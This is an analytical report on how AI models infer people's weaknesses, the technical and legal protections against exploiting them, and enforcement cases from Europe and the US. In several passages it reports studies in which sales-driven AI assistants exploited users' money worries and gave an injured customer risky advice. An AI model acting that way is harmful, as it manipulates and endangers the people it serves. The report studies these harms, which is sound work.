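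On a set of synthetic online comments, rewriting cut GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring personal traits from 71% to between 27% and 28%, depending on which model did the rewriting. The better rewriter's text scored 87 out of 100 for readability, preserved meaning and absence of invented content. In the team's results with an older model, Llama 2 13B, protection varied a lot between traits.

| Trait | Correct guesses, original text | Correct guesses, rewritten text |
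|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |

Place names and job titles are easy to replace, but rewriting barely protects income, which has only a few possible levels and shows in many small details. This is a serious gap because assistants with a sales goal exploited money worries more consistently than any other weakness.

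The same team found a suffix that people can add to their text to make a model refuse to guess their traits. Combined with rewriting, the suffix reduced accuracy to below 5% on most open models, though an attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right about 13% to 16% of the time. The team didn't test it on GPT-4o or Gemini because finding the suffix requires access to a model's word probabilities. It would probably do little against a sales assistant that adapts its pitch to a customer's tone, because the suffix works when someone asks a model outright to list a person's traits, and nobody asks the assistant to do that.

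The score of 87 measures the quality of the rewritten text, not whether a chatbot can still answer it well. The redaction experiments with GPT-5 suggest that it often can, because many personal details in prompts are incidental. However, someone who wants advice on telling his wife about his gambling debts can't leave out the debts. He would also need to run the rewriting software himself, since a bookmaker that profits from the clues has no reason to do it for him. The bookmaker can also see his deposits, whatever he writes.

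### Removing a trait from the activations

Whoever runs the model can leave the message alone and intervene inside the model. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues to race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games, and averaged the difference in activations over many pairs. This gave them a direction v for each trait (a list of numbers of length 1). While the model wrote its recommendations, they changed its activations h as follows:

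h′ = h − α·(v·h)·v

Here v·h measures how far the activations point in the trait's direction. At α = 1, the formula removes that component exactly. At α = 5, the highest setting, the component becomes −4 times its original value, so the edit pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of erasing the trait.

The edit significantly reduced recommendations that matched a stereotype of the targeted trait in seven of 18 settings, but it did so without also affecting the other trait in the conversation in only three of those seven. In the best case, with Mistral-7B, the share of gender-stereotyped films fell by 17 percentage points and the share of race-stereotyped films barely changed. With Qwen3-8B, removing race reduced age-related recommendations almost as much. The edit usually worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyped recommendations.

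General ability fell only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.6 points at α = 1 and fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still adapts to users in helpful ways, and Yan, Wu and Le point out that some adaptation is good, such as offering a child suitable films. If a bookmaker erased distress in this way, its assistant might stop exploiting upset customers, but might also stop suggesting that they take a break.

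They name a stronger method, LEACE, which they didn't test. It offers a mathematical guarantee called linear erasure. After LEACE, the average activation is the same for people with the trait and people without it, and it follows that no linear probe can achieve a lower average error than one that ignores the activations and gives everyone the same score. (This holds for the error measures that engineers normally use in training, and for the data on which they fitted the method.)

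The guarantee doesn't cover anything more complicated than a linear probe. Suppose two of a model's internal numbers are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for customers with money worries, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else, with both pairs equally likely within each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so linear erasure has nothing to remove. But the product of the two numbers still separates the groups, since it is 1 for customers with money worries and −1 for everyone else. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and can compute something like that product. A customer's own words, such as "I can't pay my rent", also remain in the conversation, where the model can read them again.

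Yan, Wu and Le didn't check whether a probe could still find the trait after their edit, so the edit may have hidden the information without removing it. Their cues were also artificial, and Holmov's results suggest that what works on artificial cues may not work in natural conversation. Finally, the same technique can add a direction as well as subtract it, so a company could use it to make its assistant treat every customer as anxious.

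### Shorter histories

A system that forgets each conversation has less evidence of a user's weaknesses. But chatbot companies increasingly store facts from earlier chats as memories, which ChatGPT and similar services let users read and delete. In *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum recommends clear retention periods, stricter defaults for sensitive subjects, and processing on the user's own device where possible. It also advises companies to test whether deletion removes a memory or only suppresses it for a while.

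Nobody seems to have measured how much short retention protects chatbot users. The advertising study allows a rough estimate, because Chen and colleagues tested the same model on single sessions of about seven advertisements each and on full histories averaging about 72 sessions.

| What Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred | From one session | From the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, correct | 59% | 75% |
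| Preferred party, correct | 35% | 40% |
| Age, average error in brackets | 1.64 | 0.85 |
| Income, average error in brackets | 3.17 | 2.73 |

Longer histories made age and gender much easier to infer, but politics and income only slightly easier. If chats are similar, short retention would mainly protect traits that emerge slowly, which may include loneliness. Sehgal and colleagues note that someone who keeps coming back for support can look ordinary in any single exchange, even though the pattern is clear over months. Short retention would hide that pattern both from a company that wants to sell the user companionship and from one that wants to suggest a counsellor.

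Switching memory off doesn't stop an assistant from using the current conversation, which was all that the assistants in Jiang's experiments needed, and it doesn't affect a risk score in the company's database. Deleting a stored memory may also leave behind the conclusions that follow from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories, which are facts a user has stated, from inferences, which go beyond them. If a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the memory may be that she was ill on Tuesday. A model could also infer that her health is poor and that she is afraid of her manager, and it can draw the same conclusions again from the next email.

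### Keeping chats away from advertisers

Monteiro and colleagues also asked people which inferences they would accept. They built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. The users rated 215 of these inferences, considered 77% accurate, and were more often curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. A woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected that anyone could draw it from her chats.

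Participants' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target them, and 2.34 if outside apps used it to act on their behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the chatbot company. The gap between the company and outsiders was the largest effect in these ratings, but the exact figures are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, most of them daily users who knew AI well.

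These preferences favour a wall between chats and advertising over a ban on inference. An assistant could still notice that a user is short of money and suggest a cheaper flight, but the wall would keep that conclusion from a lender. It would reduce the company's revenue more than the quality of the assistant's answers, which makes it attractive in theory, though no published experiment seems to have measured either effect.

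According to Monteiro and colleagues, OpenAI has introduced personalized advertisements based on the context of a conversation. Such a system doesn't need a stored profile, because a message about unpaid rent can immediately trigger a loan advertisement. To prevent that, a company would need a classifier that recognises money worries and distress, and would have to exclude those messages when selecting advertisements. It would also have to keep sales goals out of the assistant's instructions, because an assistant with such a goal can exploit what a user says without sharing it with any advertiser.

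## What does data protection law forbid a model to learn or use?

In the European Union, the GDPR restricts what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, which gives some legal protection to customers who want to keep their chats from advertisers. It covers a bookmaker's profile of a customer's weaknesses. It applies much less to a pattern learned from a million customers, and not at all to the general knowledge that people hate to lose. Other laws regulate how companies treat people, regardless of what the companies know about them.

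### Rules about one person's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their economic situation, health or behaviour. A bookmaker's risk score fits both definitions, as does a chatbot's guess that a particular customer is in debt, even if the guess is wrong. Companies outside the EU also have to comply if they offer goods or services to people in the EU.

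Every use of personal data needs a legal ground. For marketing, a bookmaker would normally rely on the customer's consent or on its own "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, sets out the test for legitimate interests in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, the company must have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the customer's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Selling bets is lawful, but sending a man a bonus because he is losing would probably fail the last condition. A bookmaker is more likely to get around the rules through consent. Consent must be specific and informed, yet a customer who ticks a box for personalised offers may not realise that his losses will determine when they arrive.

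Purpose limitation applies when a company wants to use data for something new. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one: any link between the two, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Suppose the bookmaker records cancelled withdrawals to detect addiction, then uses them to time bonuses. Customers would expect the records to protect them, the data may indicate their mental health, and the new use could lead them to gamble away their rent. Encryption wouldn't change this, so a regulator would very probably find the purposes incompatible.

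The bookmaker could avoid this test by announcing both purposes at the start. It would then have to show that the marketing purpose was legitimate, because the GDPR requires purposes to be legitimate as well as explicit. The processing would also have to be fair, which according to the EDPB means that it must not mislead people or be "unjustifiably detrimental" to them. Fairness is the GDPR principle that comes closest to a general rule against exploiting people's weaknesses, but it is vague.

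The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, strengthened data minimization somewhat in October 2024, in case C-446/21. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had sued Meta after seeing Facebook advertisements aimed at gay people, although he hadn't stated his sexual orientation on his profile. The Court ruled that a social network may not combine and analyse all the data it obtains about a person for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. Schrems had mentioned his orientation in a public panel discussion, but the Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about it from outside the platform.

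The Court didn't set a specific time limit. Its reasoning would count against a bookmaker that analysed every deposit since a customer opened an account. But the casino study that linked repeated deposits with high risk scores used only a month of data, and a bookmaker could time a bonus to a customer's losses using only that night's records.

### Which weaknesses count as sensitive?

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing certain kinds of data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists among these data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Health includes mental health, so Article 9 covers depression and gambling disorder, but it doesn't cover debt, loneliness or an impulsive personality. The GDPR treats money worries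 as ordinary data, even though sales assistants exploited them more consistently than any other weakness.

The Court of Justice widened this protection in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Article 9 doesn't list names, but readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that data get the same protection as a sensitive fact if they reveal it indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

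In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court applied the idea to online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. It held that these orders are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for someone else, because a probable link to the buyer's health is enough.

Deposits that suggest a gambling disorder may therefore be health data, but it is unclear how strong the evidence must be. In the example with a million customers, late deposits raised the chance that someone chases losses to 40%, and loss chasing alone isn't a diagnosis. Of the people researchers flagged as depressed from their ChatGPT histories, 34% had at least moderate symptoms. A court might decide that signals this weak reveal nothing about any one person, or it might reason that a company that picks out customers because they seem depressed has treated the signal as revealing. The second view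 seems better, because the first would let a company target depressed people as long as its predictions were inaccurate.

A broad reading has drawbacks, though. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling, also against Meta, on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together in bulk and can't separate them. If the collection contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set. Almost any long chat history contains such an item, as does any large collection of web text. The same rule that protects gamblers from marketing would also require a bookmaker's harm-prevention team to qualify for an exception before it could look for signs of addiction.

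### Objecting, erasing and contesting

Customers can also object to profiling that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. The right is absolute for direct marketing, so the bookmaker would have to stop profiling a customer for bonus offers after a single message from him. But he would first have to know about the profiling, and to object at a time when he may want the bonus.

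The right to erasure applies when, for example, the company no longer needs the data, or the customer withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains. A bookmaker may still keep records that other laws, such as those against money laundering, require. Even if the influence of a customer's data were perfectly removed from the bookmaker's model, the model could still recognise the customer.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, companies may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or the law authorises them. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* adds that these decisions may not rely on the special categories of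 data in Article 9 unless safeguards are in place and there is either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

Most advertisements don't affect anyone that much, but under guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018, targeted advertising can, depending on whether the company uses what it knows about people's vulnerabilities. The example in the guidelines is someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. A gambler who is short of rent money and keeps receiving bonus offers is in much the same position.

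### Does a trained model contain personal data?

All these rules apply only to personal data. If a trained model contains none, the GDPR doesn't restrict the model itself, but it still applies to what people type into the model and what the model writes about them.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relationships between them into weights, and the commissioner reasoned that no individual token or weight carries information about a person. On this view, a customer could demand access to a chatbot's output about him or have it corrected, but would have no such rights over the model itself. Another company's use of the model also wouldn't be unlawful just because the training was.

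The EDPB took a different position that December, in answer to questions from the Irish regulator. It concluded that models trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in a form that someone can extract. A model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or that the model would reveal it in reply to a query. The assessment must take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

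The technical evidence supports the EDPB's position. Google's ordinary Gemma models reproduced passages from their training text, and the South Korean chatbot repeated private conversations, regardless of what any single weight contained. But the two authorities disagree mainly about memorized facts. They disagree less than they appear to about patterns that link signs to weaknesses, because both parts of the EDPB's test concern only the people whose data trained the model. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to make inferences about other people, but this doesn't affect whether a model is anonymous under its test.

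The two rates of loss chasing in the million-customer example, 40% for late-night depositors and 5% for everyone else, are a very simple model. It would easily pass the EDPB's test, because nobody could recover any one customer's data from two averages. When a new customer deposits at one in the morning, his deposit time and his score of 40% are personal data, and the GDPR governs what the bookmaker does with them. The GDPR doesn't stop the bookmaker from keeping, selling or publishing the two rates.

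A large network that has memorized customers' messages would fail the anonymity test, and authorities could then apply the GDPR to the whole model, including the patterns it has learned. The EDPB says that differential privacy, filtering of training data and resistance to attacks can help show that a model is anonymous. A bookmaker that succeeds at all three protects the customers in its data, but it also frees its model from purpose limitation.

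If a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to operating the model, as long as operating it involves no personal data. If the company later uses the model to process customers' data, the GDPR covers that processing, but the earlier violation shouldn't make it unlawful. Authorities can still act on the original violation.

The opinion doesn't analyse the rules on special categories of data, automated decisions or compatibility of purposes, although it acknowledges that all three may matter for AI models. These are the rules most relevant to exploiting a person's weakness.

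### Would a ban on inference go too far?

An older definition of anonymity could bring the patterns a model learns under the GDPR. A 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, to which the EDPB still refers, lists three risks that anonymous data should avoid: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inference. It describes inference as "the possibility to deduce, with significant probability, the value of an attribute" from other attributes. Deducing a gambling problem from deposit times would clearly fit that description.

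*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) shows that if regulators took this definition literally, the results of a smoking study like the one that raised Mary's insurance premiums would not count as anonymous. Neither would any useful statistical model, for the reasons Dwork and Naor proved.

Cohen and colleagues also consider a weaker rule, which allows a release to change people's beliefs about someone only slightly. In their example, if Alice thought Bob had a 15% risk of cancer, the study could move her estimate by at most a tenth, to between 13.5% and 16.5%. In the betting example, the same limit would let the estimate for a late-night depositor rise from 8.5% to at most 9.35%, far below the true rate of 40%. They point out that researchers could then publish only findings that roughly confirm what people already believe.

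They doubt that this was the intended result of the 2014 opinion, and propose that anonymity rules should count only what a release reveals about a person as a result of including that person's data. Differential privacy meets all the requirements they derive, but none of the older definitions of inference does. The EDPB's two-part test is consistent with this proposal because it considers only people in the training data.

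This argument about anonymity is convincing, but it doesn't show that the law should leave patterns linking signs to weaknesses unregulated. Cohen and colleagues limit their analysis to rules that protect the people whose data went into a release. A rule that protects the next customer from a bookmaker's model has a different aim, so it needs a different kind of provision. A ban on using the pattern to sell him bets would not affect the smoking study.

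The GDPR doesn't cover general psychological knowledge, such as loss aversion, because it doesn't relate to an identifiable person. The law can restrict some of the text a model learns it from, such as a forum post in which a named user describes his debts. But a developer that removed every such post could still train on novels and textbooks, and the GDPR wouldn't restrict what the model learned from them.

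### Binding a model to its purpose

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation from data to models. A developer would have to state a model's purpose before training it, and nobody could later use the model for an incompatible purpose, even if it contained no personal data. They are especially concerned about models being used outside the setting that justified them. For example, psychiatric researchers might train a model on volunteers' recordings to help diagnose patients, and an employer might then use it to screen job applicants.

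The GDPR already contains part of this idea. It treats statistics and scientific research as compatible with whatever purpose a company collected data for. But under recital 162, one of the explanatory notes that guide how courts read the GDPR, statistical results may not support measures or decisions about a particular person. A bookmaker therefore can't rely on the statistics exemption to train a marketing model on its addiction records if the model will be used to decide who gets a bonus. The research exemption is looser because recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of research that includes privately funded work and technological development.

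The EDPB also expects authorities to ask about a model's intended purpose, including what it should be able to do and whether the developer plans to sell it. These questions come from the GDPR, so they do not apply when neither the model nor its use involves personal data, though Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule still would.

Their proposal suits the bookmaker's own models well. If the bookmaker trained a model to find gamblers who need help, it would not be allowed to use that model to choose whom to tempt, and an inspector could compare the stated purpose with the system that uses the model. But the proposal is a poor fit for general-purpose language models, because a developer could truthfully state that its model's purpose is to answer questions and help with tasks, which would exclude almost nothing.

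A company could also keep using the pattern without the model. Once the harm-prevention team has found that three growing deposits in an evening are a sign of loss chasing, anyone who has read its report can write that rule into a marketing system. Or the company could train a second model on the same logs for the stated purpose of marketing, if it had a legal ground. A strict rule might also block good uses, such as turning an old marketing model into a tool for finding people in trouble. The compatibility test could allow such uses because it takes into account the consequences for the people affected, but the company would have to justify the new use first.

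Despite these gaps, the proposal restricts the harmful use of a skill while leaving the protective use alone, which is an advantage over every technical tool that removes knowledge.

### Laws about use

The EU's AI Act follows this logic without requiring anyone to trace where a model's knowledge came from. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans two relevant kinds of AI system. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company doesn't have to have intended the distortion.

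The bans became broader as lawmakers negotiated. In *Regulating AI* (2024), Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann compare the Commission's 2021 draft with Parliament's June 2023 amendments. The draft covered only subliminal techniques and the vulnerabilities of groups defined by age or disability. It also required physical or psychological harm, so a gambler who lost only money would have had no protection. The threat from subliminal techniques, on which the draft concentrated, is doubtful. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann found no concrete evidence that AI had manipulated anyone subliminally. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites an analysis that found subliminal messages had small and statistically insignificant effects.

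The same essay argued that any psychological difference should count as a vulnerability if someone measures and exploits it. Parliament accepted a similar view and added "known or predicted personality traits" to the list, but the final law left those words out. A system that singles out impulsive people therefore escapes the second ban unless their age, disability or circumstances also make them vulnerable.

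The airline assistants show how the bans might work. The customer short of money stood to lose $270 by taking the voucher instead of the refund. His poverty could count as an economic situation, but the airline would argue that $270 isn't significant harm. The model that advised an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home clearly risked significant harm. But anxiety after an injury may not count as a listed vulnerability, so an authority might have to rely on the first ban and prove that the model used a manipulative technique.

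Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann complain that lawmakers left terms such as "manipulation" and "deception" undefined. They suggest that manipulation distorts how a person reaches a judgment, while deception gives the person false information. Boine's thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), makes the more basic criticism that EU law rests on mistaken beliefs about human rationality and free will, and so bans too little manipulation. The requirement of significant harm supports that view, because a company can take a little from each of a million people without significantly harming any of them.

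The EU's Digital Services Act has narrower rules on advertising. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from targeting ads through profiling if the profiling uses special category data, or if the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. A social network therefore can't let a bookmaker target people it has profiled as having a gambling disorder, but it could still let the bookmaker target people who seem short of money. The Act also bans manipulative design, but only on online platforms, and not for practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers. These rules usually wouldn't apply to a bookmaker's own website, where it sells its own bets.

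### Necessary to whom?

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, but some states have detailed privacy laws. California's counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, explicitly including "psychological trends" and predispositions. It therefore covers the bookmaker's conclusion that a customer is desperate, even if the customer never said so. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it, which is closer to the EDPB's view than to Hamburg's. The law excludes aggregate information about groups, so again it doesn't cover patterns.

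In California, a company's use of personal information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Consumers can also tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, which includes health data. But a bookmaker can disclose marketing as a purpose, and its deposit records are necessary for that purpose.

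Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, allows a company to collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. The company may collect, use or share sensitive data only when strictly necessary for that purpose, and may not sell it at all.

This is a much better way to define what data must be necessary for. A customer who opens a betting account has asked to place bets, and the bookmaker can take them without knowing whether he is depressed. Deposit records are a harder case because the bookmaker needs them to run the account. The limit on collection therefore allows them, and the rule on ordinary data leaves more room for using them afterwards. To protect the customer fully, Maryland would have to apply the same standard to every use of his data.

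### Two reforms in progress

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, but they haven't become law. The Council, which represents the member states, has agreed its position, but final negotiations can't begin until Parliament does the same, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, an October 2026 report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated page by the Swedish employers' group Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its talks because of divisions within its largest political group.

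The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information that could identify someone wouldn't always count as personal. An advertising company with the note "user 48213 chases losses" might then have argued that it held no personal data, because it couldn't find out who the user was. The Council rejected the change. Personal profiles depend on the definition for nearly all their legal protection.

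On training, the Council is more permissive. Its text would allow developers to train AI models on sensitive data under new safeguards, and it clarifies the legal ground for training on personal data. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects that this creates "massive loopholes". If the change becomes law, developers will find it easier to train on text in which people describe their illnesses and other troubles. The change probably won't make much difference to what models learn about human weaknesses, since today's models have already learned so much from such text. It would matter more to a company that wants to train on what its own customers have confided.

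The Commission published the second reform, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026, and neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would prohibit every trader with an online interface, not only platforms, from designing or running it in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. That would include the bookmaker's website, and presumably the assistant on it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says more study is needed on whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against AI agents and personalised prices.

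The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That description fits a man who has just lost his rent money. The table is a plausible reading of how three legal texts would treat different weaknesses, though courts could disagree about several of the entries.

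| Weakness | GDPR special categories | AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Vulnerability in the proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or gambling disorder | Yes, as health data | If it amounts to a disability | If it is a disability or gravely impairs judgment |
| Money worries | No | If serious enough to be a specific economic situation | If they gravely impair judgment |
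| Loneliness | No | Doubtful | If it gravely impairs judgment |
| Impulsive personality | No | No | Doubtful |

The specific rule on advertising is much weaker than this definition suggests. Under Article 12, the Digital Services Act's limits on targeting minors and using special category data would apply to traders in general. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include it. Article 13 does protect vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices, and a bonus might count as one. That protection applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable, and traders don't have to process extra data to find out.

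Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The condition in Article 13 also creates a problem for data minimization. A bookmaker that deletes its "problem gambler" column and relies on a pattern that is right 40% of the time could say it isn't reasonably certain about anyone. So could a marketing department without access to the harm-prevention team's risk scores, even though keeping those scores from marketing is otherwise a good idea. Lawmakers could solve this by treating what one department knows as known to the whole company, or by banning the use of signs of vulnerability to select customers, however uncertain those signs are.

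## What has enforcement achieved so far?

Fourteen cases from Europe and the United States give some idea of how well authorities and courts have enforced rules against exploiting customers' weaknesses. In some, the data revealed a psychological weakness or allowed profiling that could reveal one. In others, an authority objected to how a company had trained a model, or the company had to destroy a model. Most cases ended in a penalty or a settlement, but hardly any limited what a company's models could learn about people. Appeals are still delaying payment of most of the money in the European fines.

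### A gambler against his bookmaker

One lawsuit closely resembles the betting example. RTM, a recovering gambling addict whose name the courts keep secret, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its conduct between 2017 and 2019. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* (2026), he alleged that the company gathered extensive data about his gambling and used it to profile him and send him personalised marketing that fuelled his addiction. The company denied wrongdoing.

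The High Court in London ruled for RTM on January 23, 2025. He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent to cookies, profiling and marketing, but the judge held that this wasn't enough. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) summarises her reasoning. She asked whether he had consented in his own mind, whether his choice was fully autonomous, and whether the bookmaker's evidence met a minimum standard. She answered no to all three, largely because of his gambling and the vulnerability that came with it. If that ruling had stood, bookmakers could hardly have relied on a gambling addict's consent.

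The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on April 21, 2026. The company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that his agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what he was thinking, and his vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented. The court also rejected a suggestion, made by the bookmaker itself and the UK's data protection regulator, that it should matter whether a company knew, or should have known, that a customer was a problem gambler. On this view, a "high risk" score in the customer's file makes no difference to whether his consent is valid.

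The objective test has some merit, because a website can't examine the mind of everyone who ticks a box, and a bookmaker that tried would have to collect even more data about its customers' mental state. But the test means that other rules must do more to protect addicts. IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, written for the gambling industry, welcomes the decision but notes its warnings about treating vulnerable people's data fairly.

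The Court of Appeal also held that the company's profiling of RTM for marketing wasn't necessarily unlawful, and sent the case back to the High Court. On September 28, 2026, RTM received permission for part of a further appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). One question he raised is whether consent has a subjective element.

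### Therapy, illness and a virtual companion

BetterHelp, the best known online counselling company, asked new customers to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company promised to keep such information private, then shared customers' data with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In a 2023 settlement, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million towards refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

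The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp used people's history of therapy to have Facebook find others like them. Facebook's system would have learned what therapy clients have in common and used it to identify strangers, which is a commercial use of a pattern linking signs to weaknesses. Facebook wasn't a party to the settlement, so the order couldn't require it to discard that pattern.

California's attorney general relied on purpose limitation in a July 2025 settlement with Healthline, a health information website. Healthline had told advertisers the titles of articles people read, including some that suggested the reader had just received a serious diagnosis. The attorney general argued that readers wouldn't expect the company to use their data this way. Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million and stop sharing titles of that kind. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro's study seemed to want this kind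 of separation between sensitive data and advertisers.

The third company, Luka, makes Replika, an app that creates a virtual companion to act as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the app in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to the EDPB's summary of the decision, Luka had not identified a legal ground for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it didn't check users' ages even though it said it excluded minors.

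Luka broke the GDPR's rule on data minimization, among others, but that finding seems to concern the missing age checks, not what the app learned about lonely adults. The Garante also announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, including what personal data the company used and whether it anonymised them. That inquiry could matter more than the fine, which was under appeal when the Garante announced it in May 2025.

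### Fines for profiling

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 for analysing members' behaviour to target advertisements. Its definition of this analysis includes facts that a company infers about someone (Data Protection Commission, 2024). LinkedIn had relied on consent for some of the data and on its legitimate interests or its contract with members for the rest, and the regulator rejected all three grounds. It also found that LinkedIn had breached the GDPR's principle of fairness. A regulator could make the same finding against a bookmaker that times bonuses to a customer's losses. The Commission ordered LinkedIn to bring its processing into line with the law, but didn't order it to delete a model.

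Norway's €8.6 million fine against the advertising company Xandr is much smaller, but it may be more useful to people with a weakness to hide. Xandr handled real-time bidding, the instant auctions in which advertisers compete to show someone an advertisement, for Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* explains that a person's use of Grindr alone counted as data about their sexual orientation. By the same logic, use of an app for recovering gamblers could count as health data. Xandr had relied on invalid consent that Grindr collected, and the authority held that each company must check the consent for itself.

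In the Spanish authority's case against Openbank, the bank had automatically sorted customers' payments into spending categories and refused to turn this off for a customer who objected. This sorting helps people budget, but it can also reveal that someone gambles or lives on credit. According to *Bußgeld gegen Openbank* (Holzhofer, 2026), the bank considered the feature an inseparable part of its contract, while the authority accused it of having no legal ground for the sorting. The authority set the fine at €1.5 million. Openbank paid €1.2 million, without admitting fault, because it got a 20% discount for paying before the decision.

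By far the largest of these fines, €824,990,000, went to Uber in August 2026. Its software had blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement over suspected fraud or poor passenger ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The case didn't concern a psychological weakness, but it suggests that breaking the GDPR's limits on automated decisions can be expensive. Those limits would be harder to use against bonus offers, because a blocked account affects someone's income much more obviously.

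### Orders to destroy a model

American authorities have gone further than European ones in making companies delete what they built with unlawful data. The FTC first did this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. A personality quiz app had collected the Facebook Likes of its users and their friends, and the consultancy's partners used the Likes to predict personality scores for American voters. The FTC found the collection deceptive and ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from them.

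Deleting this model probably achieved little, although it came closer to modelling human weakness than any other model in these cases. The company was already bankrupt, and Kosinski and his colleagues had published the general method in 2013, so anyone else with enough Likes and test results could build a similar model.

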